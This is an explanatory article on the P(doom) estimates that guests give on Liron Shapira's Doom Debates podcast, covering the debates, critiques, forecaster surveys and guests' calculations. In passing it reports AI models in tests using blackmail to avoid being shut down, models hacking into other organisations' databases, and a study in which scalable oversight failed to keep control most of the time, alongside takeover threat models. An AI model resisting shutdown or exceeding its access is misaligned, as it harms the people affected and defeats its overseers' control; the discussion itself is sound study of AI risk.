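# Guests' P(doom) figures on Liron Shapira's Doom Debates podcast

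## The podcast and the question it asks

Doom Debates is a podcast and YouTube show about whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. Liron Shapira, a software engineer and technology entrepreneur, started it in mid-2024. He regularly asks his guests, "What's your P(doom)?" P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing catastrophe. Some people count only human extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. The programmer Tim Tyler used the expression as early as 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn of AI's dangers.

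Shapira takes a side in the debate he hosts. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from the summer of 2026, he traces his views to the age of 20, when he began reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already arguing that AI would probably kill everyone. He is now 38 and agrees with Yudkowsky "on just about everything of import". By his own account, before the show he was active mainly on Twitter, where he debated self-described accelerationists and the hacker George Hotz in live audio sessions. In the *Doom Debates* episode notes, Shapira states the mission as making the public aware that AI may soon cause extinction and building the social infrastructure for good debate about it.

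The podcast's format varies. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* (2024) lists debates with the economist Robin Hanson and with Hotz, listener Q&As, and many "reaction" episodes, in which Shapira plays or reads someone else's argument, such as Steven Pinker's or Richard Sutton's, and answers it. To prepare for the Hanson debate, he recorded an episode arguing against his own side. He also moderates debates between two guests and takes live calls. At LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira (2026) sat in front of an audience that raised flags when it wanted a new challenger.

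Shapira's *Doom Debates* had reached 170 episodes by June 2026 and was adding about two a week. Its audience figures are less certain. Shapira gave some in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (Shapira, 2026), a February 2026 talk to the Frame Fellowship, a programme for people who make AI safety videos. He reported about 2,000 watch hours per video, a thousand Substack subscribers and an audience that was 96% male. The transcript also gives a figure of 150,000 YouTube subscribers, which looks high compared with the other numbers.

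### What an answer can mean

The question has its own segment, a trademark sign and a jingle, which Shapira's producer, Ori Nagle, hummed at the start of a livestream that Shapira (2026) hosted in May. It may come within five minutes in a debate with one guest, or after an hour in a long interview. Sometimes Shapira asks again at the end to see whether the conversation has changed anyone's answer. When he asked the streamer Destiny again, he added a limit of twenty years.

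The short form of the question, "What's your P(doom)?", has no time limit. At the Frame Fellowship, the organiser had to ask whether Shapira meant the next five years, and he said roughly twenty. The short form also doesn't specify what the speaker should assume, so one person can honestly give two different answers. One fellow gave 80% if people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, and an unspecified lower figure overall, because people might decide not to build it.

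The definition of doom can change an answer just as much, so a figure given without its definition can mislead listeners. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that it would go extinct as a result of building it.

The figures also differ in whose judgment they express. An inside view is an estimate based on one's own reasoning about the subject, before weighing what others think. An all-things-considered estimate also weighs other people's judgments and general track records. In 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his inside view and 10–20% after allowing for other people's views. Another of the Frame fellows said he lacked the technical knowledge to form his own figure, so he relied on Hinton and a survey of researchers, which put him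 at 10–20%. That is a sensible way to form a belief, but it adds no new evidence, and averaging his number with Hinton's counts Hinton's judgment twice.

### Shapira's own figure

Shapira puts his own P(doom) at 50% by 2050. In the summer 2026 interview, he defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of all the value the future could have held. He then offered a definition he thought cleaner, that the future will contain less value than the present does. Both definitions cover extinction as well as a world where some people survive with very little left to live for.

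He expects most of the danger early. He gave such an outcome a 40% chance by the early 2030s, and gave a 10% chance to a "foom", a sudden runaway in which AI improves itself, within a year or perhaps two. Taken literally, these figures leave 10 of the 50 percentage points for the rest of the period to 2050. If the world is still intact in, say, 2033, he should therefore cut his estimate for 2050 to about one in six (0.10 divided by the remaining 0.60).

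Shapira's figure has stayed at about 50%, but the date attached to it has moved later. In July 2025, on a joint episode with the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, he gave a 50% chance that civilization ends by 2040. In February 2026 he gave about 50% over roughly twenty years, and by the summer the date was 2050. Unless the 2040s carry no risk, the later date implies a slightly lower estimate. Shapira probably wouldn't consider the change important, since he says he is flexible by "tens of percents".

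Shapira himself took up the question "Is My P(Doom) Lowering?" near the start of the December broadcast of *Doom Debates LIVE Call-In Show!* (Shapira, 2025). Three months later, in *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, a viewer asked which optimists had influenced him. Before naming any person, he named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which he had been using every day. He admitted that he would once have predicted that agents this capable would run wild, and they had not. He therefore counts each day of useful, harmless work as slight evidence for the optimists, which he calls "Bayesian pennies", because a long safe record can still end in disaster, as a turkey's does at Thanksgiving.

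Weak evidence changes a probability very little. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds of the claim. Suppose a quiet year of AI agents is nine-tenths as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. Even odds become 0.9 to 1, or 47%, and Shapira would still call that 50%. He said he would move further if an AI could build a company from scratch better than he can and left everyone alive. His prediction of runaway AI, he said, had always assumed superhuman skill at carrying a project from start to finish. That makes his view testable in principle, but it also means that good behaviour by weaker systems can hardly count against it. A critic may fairly ask why he expected trouble from weaker systems at all.

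### Eleven ways off the train

At LessOnline Shapira argued for doom in three steps: godlike AI is coming soon, its makers will fail to align the first such systems, and even aligned ones would settle into a balance of power that kills people. Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. For guests who disagree he keeps a longer list of possible objections, the Doom Train. Its 11 stops are claims, and a listener who rejects AI doom must get off at one or more of them:

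1. AI that matches people across the board is still a long way off.
2. AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence.
3. AI cannot threaten anyone physically.
4. Greater intelligence brings greater moral goodness.
5. Developers already have a safe way of building AI.
6. AI's abilities will grow at a pace people can manage.
7. AI will not try to conquer the universe.
8. Researchers can solve the alignment of superintelligence.
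9. Once they have solved it, peace will follow.
10. A superintelligence that does not share human goals will spare humans anyway.
11. The case for doom rests on bad reasoning about what anyone can know.

The list is useful because a guest who has answered 2% has to say which part of the argument fails when Shapira asks "Where do you get off?" The guest need not be sure that it fails at any single stop, since modest doubts at several can together produce a low figure. One guest, Liam Robins, used the list to calculate his own. The eleventh stop differs from the others because someone could think that Shapira reasons badly and still believe that AI will kill everyone.

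### One bit of information

Shapira does not treat the answers he collects as very precise. He considers anything from 10% to 90% reasonable and sees little point in arguing over 30% versus 70%. In the summer 2026 interview, he said he uses his own figure of 50% to show how far he is from people who say 0.01%.

Shapira therefore estimates that the question yields about one bit of information, as much as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The answer shows whether a person falls inside the 10% to 90% range or is very confident one way or the other. Shapira has said that more than a third of his guests do not accept the range. If the split were exactly one third to two thirds, the answer would give 0.92 bits, so his estimate is fair. He says that if nearly everybody gave a figure inside the range, he would agree that P(doom) was a dumb meme.

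Shapira also claims that views on policy often follow from the number. His favourite example is the November 2025 debate in which the physicist Max Tegmark (above 90%) argued for banning superintelligence and the policy analyst Dean Ball (below 0.1%) argued against a ban. The example supports his claim about the number, but the single bit of whether a figure falls inside or outside the 10–90% range doesn't distinguish the two men, since both are outside it, at opposite ends. The same month, Shapira hosted Max Harms and Jeremy Gillen, a current and a former researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Although both see superintelligence as an imminent extinction threat, they spent more than two hours disagreeing about whether an AI built to accept correction is worth pursuing.

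### Should anyone give a number?

Critics of P(doom) often begin with its vagueness. A figure such as "40%" sounds exact, so two people can compare figures for quite different events without noticing. "I'm worried about AI" does little harm because everyone can hear that it is vague. The obvious reply is that "worried" conveys even less than a number, and that people can define the event when asking or answering. This works whenever someone does it, but the short form of Shapira's question doesn't require it.

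The economics columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, applies a stricter test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline, and wait. Shapira's 50% has a deadline, but nobody can measure "more than 99% of future value". If the forecast is the death of all humans, nobody will ever be able to score the pessimists as right, so waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic", as Harford puts it.

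Another complaint is that a bare percentage is fatalistic, because it makes the outcome seem beyond human control when whether AI kills people depends on what people do. The usual answer is that a forecast can already include what the forecaster expects people to do, and that one person's choices barely change the forecast. The second point is much less true of a government, or of a public that acts together. At LessOnline, an audience member called Federico suggested to Shapira that if the show frightens people, researchers will turn to safety, progress will slow and the risk will fall. Shapira replied that humanity "is generally insane" and that he saw no such feedback loop. His 50% therefore reflects a low opinion of how people will respond, and a guest who agreed with him on every technical point could reasonably give a lower figure. Guests could make this difference visible by giving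 two figures, one for the case where companies carry on as they are and one overall.

The most widely held objection is that extinction has no base rate. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) contrasts extinction with rain and plane crashes, for which forecasters have long records, and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that averaging many experts' estimates does not help if none of the experts has any data. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Shapira devoted a Doom Debates episode to them, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), and attributed their position to a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian basics.

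He argues that a Bayesian probability is a degree of belief and needs no record of past cases. People bet on events that have never happened before whenever they use a prediction market, and some are reliably better at it than others. As evidence that the skill is real, he cites superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. This is a sound defence of having a number, but it does not answer Kapoor and Narayanan, who can accept that degrees of belief make sense and still say that nobody has shown any skill at this kind of question. Tournament forecasters earn their reputations by predicting many events that resolve within a few years, and they cannot practise on extinction in that way.

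Harford describes one attempt to narrow the gap, a project Tetlock has joined in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, starting from a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The theory is that forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked and may be informative about the larger ones. The project's forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Shapira's figure for the same year is at least ten times that, and the outcome he is estimating is mostly far worse.

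Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the Increments podcast, object in principle to giving a P(doom), so more data would not change their minds. They debated Shapira for nearly three hours in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Shapira defended Bayesian reasoning, while Masrani and Chugg defended the philosophy of Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try to refute them, and that assigning probabilities to those explanations isn't useful. The slides Chugg and Masrani posted with the episode cover one of his themes, "Content vs Probability". Popper argued that a theory with more content can be false in more ways and is therefore less probable, so people who look for probable statements will end up with empty ones.

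This bears on P(doom) more directly than it may seem to. "AI somehow ruins the future by 2050" can have a high probability because it says so little about how. Each added detail, such as an engineered virus or a copy of a program that escapes its makers, lowers the probability and gives critics something to attack. Shapira's answer to people who think the future unknowable is that reasoning sometimes reaches further than they expect; Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes without having to go and look. But Euclid was working from exact definitions, and nobody has those for superintelligence. The Bayesian's better reply is a practical one. A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to act before anyone has refuted anything, and it will weigh the danger somehow, whether or not it writes the weight down. (Chugg and Masrani, for their part, ended their show notes by asking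 listeners for their "credence" that a second debate would be as much fun.)

Finally, Harford questions whether P(doom) figures are useful, and whether swapping them is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He retells a story of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what kinds of machine would supply it. Even if their total had been exactly right, they would have missed the laptop. Likewise, a P(doom) of 10% doesn't show what to prepare for. The complaint is fair for a number in a tweet, but on Doom Debates the number usually comes with an hour or two of argument, and a guest who gives one can expect Shapira to ask where it came from.

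## The range of answers, from under 0.1% to 99.999%

Guests have given Shapira answers from about 0.01% to 99.999%. The table lists thirteen people, roughly from the highest figure to the lowest. The show has some 170 episodes, and the table leaves out many people Shapira has asked, including Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi and the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. A dash marks an answer that circulates without a definition of doom.

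| Guest | Role | Episode | Answer | What doom meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist | 2024 | 99.999% | – |
| Nethys | Pseudonymous follower of Yudkowsky | 2024 | 99.999% | – |
| Michael Ellsberg | Writer | 2025 | 99% | – |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT | 21 November 2025 | Over 90% | People lose control of AI, assuming no regulation |
| Emad Mostaque | Former head of Stability AI | 21 April 2026 | 50% | – |
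| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | 2025 | 8–12% | – |
| Liam Robins | Student | 2025 | 3%, later 8% | – |
| Matthew Adelstein | Philosophy blogger | 10 February 2026 | 2.6% | – |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist | 2025 | 1–2% | – |
| Robin Hanson | Economist | 8 July 2024 | Below 1% | Near-term extinction from AI |
| Dean Ball | Policy analyst, former White House adviser | 21 November 2025 | About 0.01% | AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people |
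| Michael Timothy Bennett | AI researcher | 2025 | "Tiny" | – |
| Devin Elliot | Software engineer | 2025 | Declined to give one | – |

Tegmark's and Ball's answers come from Shapira's published transcript of *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, and Shapira quoted Marcus's and Buterin's figures at the end of that episode. Four of the other answers appear in episode titles. Two titles in the 2024 list from Doom Debates include 99.999%, and two from 2026 include Mostaque's 50% and Adelstein's "Only 2.6%". The extreme answers are the easiest to find because titles have to attract viewers, and 99.999% does that better than 20%.

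An episode's release date can also be misleading, because some debates came out long after they were recorded. Shapira recorded the debate with Hotz in August 2023, and it came out in June 2024. He debated the researcher Quintin Pope in October 2023, but the episode didn't come out until March 2026, by which time either man might have changed his mind.

Of the thirteen guests in the table, four answered above 90%, six answered below 10%, and one refused to answer. The other two fall within Shapira's 10–90% range, counting Buterin by the midpoint of his own range. Ten of the twelve who answered are therefore outside Shapira's range, a far higher share than the "more than a third" he reports for his guests in general. The two figures are compatible because his is a minimum and the table overrepresents striking answers, so the table's proportions are not a reliable guide to the show's.

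Small changes in the figures would also move people across the line. Robins's final figure was 8%, the bottom of Buterin's range, yet the count puts them on opposite sides. Tegmark's figure applies only if governments do nothing. He told Shapira he was "actually quite optimistic" because he expects them to act, so his overall figure could well be inside the range.

The figures at the top of the table differ more than they seem to. Mostaque's 50% is odds of 1 to 1, Ellsberg's 99% is 99 to 1, and Yampolskiy's 99.999% is 99,999 to 1. Moving from Mostaque's view to Ellsberg's would take evidence with a Bayes factor of 99, and moving from Ellsberg's to Yampolskiy's would take a further factor of about 1,000. Someone who means 99.999% literally expects to be wrong once in 100,000 such judgments, which is a high standard for any argument about a technology that does not exist yet. It is probably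 fairer to interpret Yampolskiy's figure as "certain" and Ball's 0.01%, which he followed with "or something like that", as "very unlikely".

### The Tegmark–Ball debate

Shapira's best case for the importance of P(doom) is the debate between Tegmark and Ball. They debated a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

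Tegmark spent most of his time on a different proposal, something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States before companies can sell them. An AI company would have to show independent experts, with numbers, that its system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He compared this to nuclear power, where by his account a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. He said such a law would not need to define superintelligence, because it would list the harms society refuses to accept and leave the definitions to the companies.

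Ball first objected to the ban itself. He expects that by about 2030 some AI systems will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and will be better than anyone at law and programming. He sees nothing inherently dangerous in such systems, but a law against superintelligence might ban them. He also argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe, so a ban would need an exception for some approved group, which would then have a monopoly.

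Ball also disliked the FDA comparison. He argued that a regulator for such a general technology would soon face concerns about lost jobs as well as extinction, and that established industries would use it to block competitors. He preferred to let companies gain experience, let courts deal with the harms, and turn the lessons into standards later. He conceded that lawsuits are a poor answer to the worst cases. No AI company could pay for a pandemic that cost a hundred trillion dollars, and Tegmark pointed out that nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

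After more than an hour, Shapira asked for the chance of a runaway superintelligence that is "too late to control", assuming no new regulation. Ball asked whether doom meant extinction, and Shapira said it meant extinction or something close to it, such as half of humanity dying and the rest returning to caves. Tegmark wondered whether a permanent society like the one in *1984* would count. Ball then put the chance of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at 0.01%.

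Tegmark put the chance that "we lose control" at over 90% if there is no regulator. He drew on a paper he had written with three MIT students about scalable oversight, in which AI systems supervise more capable ones in a chain. He said control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario.

The 92% figure covers only one method of control under the paper's own assumptions. Tegmark used his own judgment to extend it to the whole world's prospects, and he acknowledged this by inviting anyone with a better method to publish it.

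The two men were also answering different questions. Tegmark's 90% was for losing control of AI, which people could survive, while Ball's 0.01% was for a deadly takeover. But that difference can't explain much of the gap. If Ball accepted Tegmark's 90% and kept his own figure, he would have to believe that only about one loss of control in 9,000 leads to mass death. They mainly disagreed about what happens without regulation. Ball did not think that any leading company would release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark was worried about dangers that companies don't foresee, and answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have released it either if they had known.

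Ball was also confident because people adapt. He said someone who had seen today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted the end of elections and of software engineering. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of gradual social damage, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden loss of control, which would leave little time to adapt. Tegmark said the feedback loops of earlier technology had stayed slow because humans were part of them.

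### Does the number decide the policy?

Shapira concluded afterwards that both men's policies were "totally downstream" of their P(doom). He thought that if they met halfway, at 25% or 40%, they would start to propose very similar things. (He also rounded Ball's figure up to 0.1%, ten times what Ball had said.)

Ball said that every system of advance approval has to meet a high burden of proof. A higher chance of catastrophe is the most obvious way to meet it, and someone who puts that chance at 90% can hardly recommend waiting for the courts.

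But a ban is worth having only if it lowers the risk enough to justify the harm it does, and P(doom) doesn't measure either. One ten-thousandth of eight billion people is 800,000, so if Ball thought a ban would work and do little harm, his own figure would be a good reason to want one. He opposes it because he thinks it would do a great deal of harm. His nightmare is a tyranny in which a small group controls the most powerful tools and most people have little say in their own lives. He finds that outcome "very likely" and thinks licensing AI would make it more likely. He even suspects that such a regime could make AI less safe. If he is right about that, a higher P(doom) would give him more reason to resist regulation.

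Ball imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support the law, but its results would not worry him, because he expects the justices would vote nine to nothing to let a model like GPT-7 through. He worries instead about a panel of interest groups voting on whether the model might eliminate jobs. His argument is about how institutions behave, and a person could accept it at almost any P(doom). The two men were also closer on policy than on P(doom). By the end, Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with a single light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. Ball had already said he was open to requiring evidence from safety tests, depending on the details.

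Other guests weaken Shapira's claim further. Adelstein's 2.6%, for example, is far closer to Ball's answer than to Tegmark's in percentage points, yet Shapira says in the episode notes that he and Adelstein agreed on the "potential" necessity of a global pause. Adelstein may not want a pause now, but even with a low figure he was willing to consider the policy that Shapira associates with high ones.

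Vardi's case is less decisive. He expects AI to put people out of work rather than kill them (the episode's phrase is "We're not doomed, we're screwed"), but he signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could consistently sign it, because it calls for attention to the risk, not a ban.

Mostaque and Shapira both put P(doom) at 50% but favor different responses. Shapira has long argued for pausing AI, while Mostaque plans to build a company, Intelligent Internet, whose network of AI systems is supposed to act as a counterweight. In the episode with Robins, Shapira discussed policies that make sense at every level of P(doom), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that policy depends entirely on the number. A person's P(doom) seems to reflect how urgently they want action more than which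 action they want.

### Who comes on the show

Shapira began with whoever was willing, and several debates in the first few weeks were with listeners. They included a pseudonymous volunteer, RJ, and a man named Rob, who thought a superintelligence would never attack because it could not be 100% sure of winning. Hanson, one of the biggest influences on Shapira's thinking, came on within a month. By 2026 the guests included a physicist who helps set the Doomsday Clock, a candidate for governor of California and a co-writer of the film *Don't Look Up*.

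Many guests have already taken a public position. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, had explained in his newsletter why the case for doom did not convince him, as Shapira notes in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*. Others are allies who come to compare views, such as Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Few guests of either kind would say "perhaps 5%, I haven't thought about it much", so the record probably has fewer figures in the middle and more at both ends than it otherwise would.

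Some critics appear on the show only in recordings. Thirteen episode titles in the 2024 list from Doom Debates contain the words "Liron Reacts". Narayanan was the subject of two of them but was not a guest that year. Shapira wrote that he was debating Pinker "in my head". But a reaction can lead to an invitation. Shapira responded to a video by the fitness influencer Mike Israetel in July 2024, and Israetel later came on the show twice. Keith Duggar, who co-hosts another AI podcast, also debated Shapira after Shapira reacted to him.

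People who never reply give no figure. Some of them may think the question is silly, though Masrani and Chugg came on the podcast to argue that it is.

### What a panel of forecasters said

A survey avoids some of these problems because its organisers choose respondents for their knowledge and ask them all the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month, and superforecasters and members of the public also answer (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The paper's authors include Tetlock and, despite his doubts about P(doom), Narayanan.

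The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Some questions asked them to assume a particular pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The middle row of figures below assumes neither scenario and comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

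| Experts' median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The definition is looser than most guests' because it counts killing a tenth of humanity as doom. That is much easier than killing everyone, so the same person should give a higher figure for it than for extinction. The definition is also stricter in one way, because it excludes a takeover that kills few people, which Tegmark or Shapira could count as doom.

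Even with the lower bar, the median expert forecast reaches 10% only for 2100, and only if progress is rapid. For 2050, at least half of the experts gave 2% or less. Shapira's range therefore excludes the typical expert, along with many of his guests. If 10–90% is the range of reasonable answers, he has to say either that most of a carefully chosen panel is being unreasonable about 2050 or that the panel's question doesn't cover most of what he fears. He could argue the second, since he defines doom by lost value, but many of the futures he fears would also kill more than a tenth of humanity.

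Measured in odds, Ball is further from the median expert than Shapira is. The median expert's 2% is 1 to 49, Shapira's 50% is 1 to 1, and Ball's 0.01% is 1 to 9,999. Shapira is therefore 49 times more pessimistic than the median expert, and Ball is about 200 times more optimistic. Tegmark, at 9 to 1 or more, is at least 440 times more pessimistic than the median expert, but his figure is for a different event and assumes no regulation.

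The Forecasting Research Institute compares the experts with the other two groups on a much smaller event, AI killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave that a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. But in an earlier tournament in 2022, which Rose Hadshar described in a post written with the institute, the 80 superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, against 12% for the experts. The two studies used different people, so the fall from 12% to 5% among experts does not show that any of them became less worried.

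In their written explanations, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Ball and Tegmark had argued over much the same question, and the panel had no more evidence about it than they did.

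The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked four leading AI models similar questions. On 10 September 2026, their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' figure. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so none would fall inside Shapira's range. The institute points out that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July, but the doubt about tournament records applies to that benchmark too. The models also learned from much of the same human writing about AI risk, so their rough agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the experts are right.

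## Two guests who calculated their figure: Liam Robins and Matthew Adelstein

Liam Robins and Matthew Adelstein both published the arithmetic behind their answers, so anyone can change an assumption and see how the total changes. Robins studies mathematics at George Washington University and is considering a career in AI policy. Adelstein writes a philosophy blog called Bentham's Bulldog. Each broke the case for doom into steps, gave each step a probability and got a total near 3%. Robins has since raised his figure to 17.42%, mostly because he changed his mind about how much to defer to other people.

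### Robins's inside view

Robins debated Shapira at a conference in June 2025 and then worked through the Doom Train on his own. On 12 June, he published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), in which he gave nearly every stop a probability of being true. By 23 June he had raised the figure to 3.38% and changed the title to match.

Robins made that revision by changing one estimate. He had split the stop about conquest into three possibilities: that AI has no goals of its own (2%), that its goals match human ones by default (40%), and that its goals differ but don't lead it to expand (8%). He then read an Anthropic paper reporting that leading models, in tests, would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He cut the second possibility from 40% to 15%, which lowered the total for the stop from 50% to 25%.

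| Stop | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI is a long way off | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI cannot far surpass people | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI is no physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence brings goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5–6. People stop a rogue AI in time | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI will not try to conquer | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Researchers can align superintelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
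| 9. Peace follows | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned AI spares humans | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Inside view** | **30.6%** | **37.5%** | **42.2%** |
| **Final figure** | **2.76%** | **3.38%** | **17.42%** |

Robins merged stops 5 and 6 because he thought they were the same question. He gave no number to the last stop, the claim that the case for doom is bad reasoning. He thought the difficulty of prediction counted equally against optimists.

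The numbers can't all be multiplied together, because stop 9 adds a second route to doom. In the version of 23 June, the chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives soon is 0.85 × 0.99, or 84%. Such an AI could be harmless because it can't hurt anyone physically, intelligence has made it good, it doesn't want to take over, or researchers have aligned it. There is a 35% chance that it arrives and none of these is true. People then have an 80% chance of failing to stop it, and it almost never spares them, which gives 27.7%.

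The other route to doom is conflict in the 49% of cases where the AI is harmless or aligned. Robins gives peace only an 80% chance in those cases, so a fifth of them, or 9.8% of the total, still end in doom. The two routes add up to 37.5%. About a quarter of his inside-view figure therefore comes from cases where the AI is harmless or aligned, and that quarter depends on a probability he told Shapira was "based on vibes".

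### From 38% to 3%

Robins then multiplied his inside view of 37.5% by three numbers. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought humanity would probably be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed calm. Their product is 0.09, so the result was 3.38%.

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, but he applied them to a percentage, and Bayes factors apply to odds. His inside view, expressed as odds, is 0.6 to 1. The three factors reduce that to 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1%, so his figure was about a third lower than his own assumptions implied.

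The three factors also overlap. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom were wrong and that AI companies are continuing their work, so their low estimates probably reflect both facts already. Multiplying by all three counts some evidence more than once.

In the episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira objected that Robins had picked three considerations that all lowered his figure, and that someone else could raise it again by adding that Earth has had several mass extinctions. Robins replied that those extinctions were evidence about the next thousand years, but very little evidence about one technology in the next twenty. Shapira also noticed that the calculation had produced the same 3% that Robins felt intuitively. Robins said his intuition was 3% because he had already been thinking along these lines. That may be true, but because the calculation ended at the figure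 he started with, it can't do much to confirm that figure.

### What moved on the show

Doom Debates released the episode on 15 July 2025. Robins and Shapira argued longest over the stop that intelligence brings goodness, which Robins had put at 30% and Shapira at 2%. Robins suggested that a being that truly understood suffering might want to prevent it, and that the cleverest people are mostly decent. Shapira answered that some psychopaths are cleverer than 99% of people and never reform. He thought that people evolved morality because cooperation benefits them, and that an AI that doesn't need anyone has no such reason to be kind. Robins said he could plausibly come down to 20% or even 15%, but he would want to hear from a good defender of the idea first.

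Shapira congratulated him on the concession, but it never entered the final sum. Had Robins used 15%, his inside view would have risen to 42.0%. He changed only the three adjustments:

- The record of failed predictions went from 0.75 to 0.8. Shapira had pointed out that people in a world about to end in 2027 would also look back and find that humanity had never died out. Robins agreed that his factor wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning, but he still wanted to give the record some weight.
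- The superforecasters went from 0.2 to 0.4. Shapira cited the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had put an AI catastrophe at 32%, and said that many of the low estimates came before ChatGPT.
- The insiders went from 0.6 to 0.7. Shapira read out praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, from a former director at the White House National Security Council and a former under secretary of homeland security. Robins said the first of these did move him.

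The new factors multiply to 0.224, which reduces 37.5% to 8.4%, and Robins rounded this to 8%. If he had applied the factors to odds instead of probabilities, the result would have been about 12%, inside Shapira's 10–90% range. Most of the rise came from the superforecaster factor, and Robins had good reason to trust the superforecasters less than he did. The 0.12% average he relied on came from a study that ran in April and May 2023 and deliberately recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. He told Shapira that he wouldn't put much trust in any prediction from before the middle of 2023, and the study was done before then.

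A 3% chance of doom is odds of about 32 to 1 against, and 8% is 11.5 to 1. Shapira said 33 to 1 and 13 to 1, and compared the change to a move from 50% to more than 90%. That overstates it, because the odds of doom rose by a factor of 2.8, which would take someone from 50% to 74%. It is still a large change for an hour's conversation, and Shapira counted Robins as within his range, allowing a "margin of error". But when Shapira asked for a gut feeling at the end, Robins said about 5%. He had said earlier that his 95% error bars ran from one in a thousand to 80% or 90%.

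### How 8% became 17.42%

A year later, Robins (2026) went through the stops again in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He lowered the chance that human-level AI is far off, because agents had improved so much and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics. He halved the chance that intelligence brings goodness, partly because capable models had done things that were wrong by their own account, such as hacking into other organisations' databases.

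He became more hopeful about stopping a rogue AI. He had feared that AI would go from harmless to deadly in one jump, but a series of alarming but non-catastrophic incidents had caught the attention of companies and governments. Without this change, his inside view would have been 46.9%, so the change cancelled about half of the increase from the other two stops.

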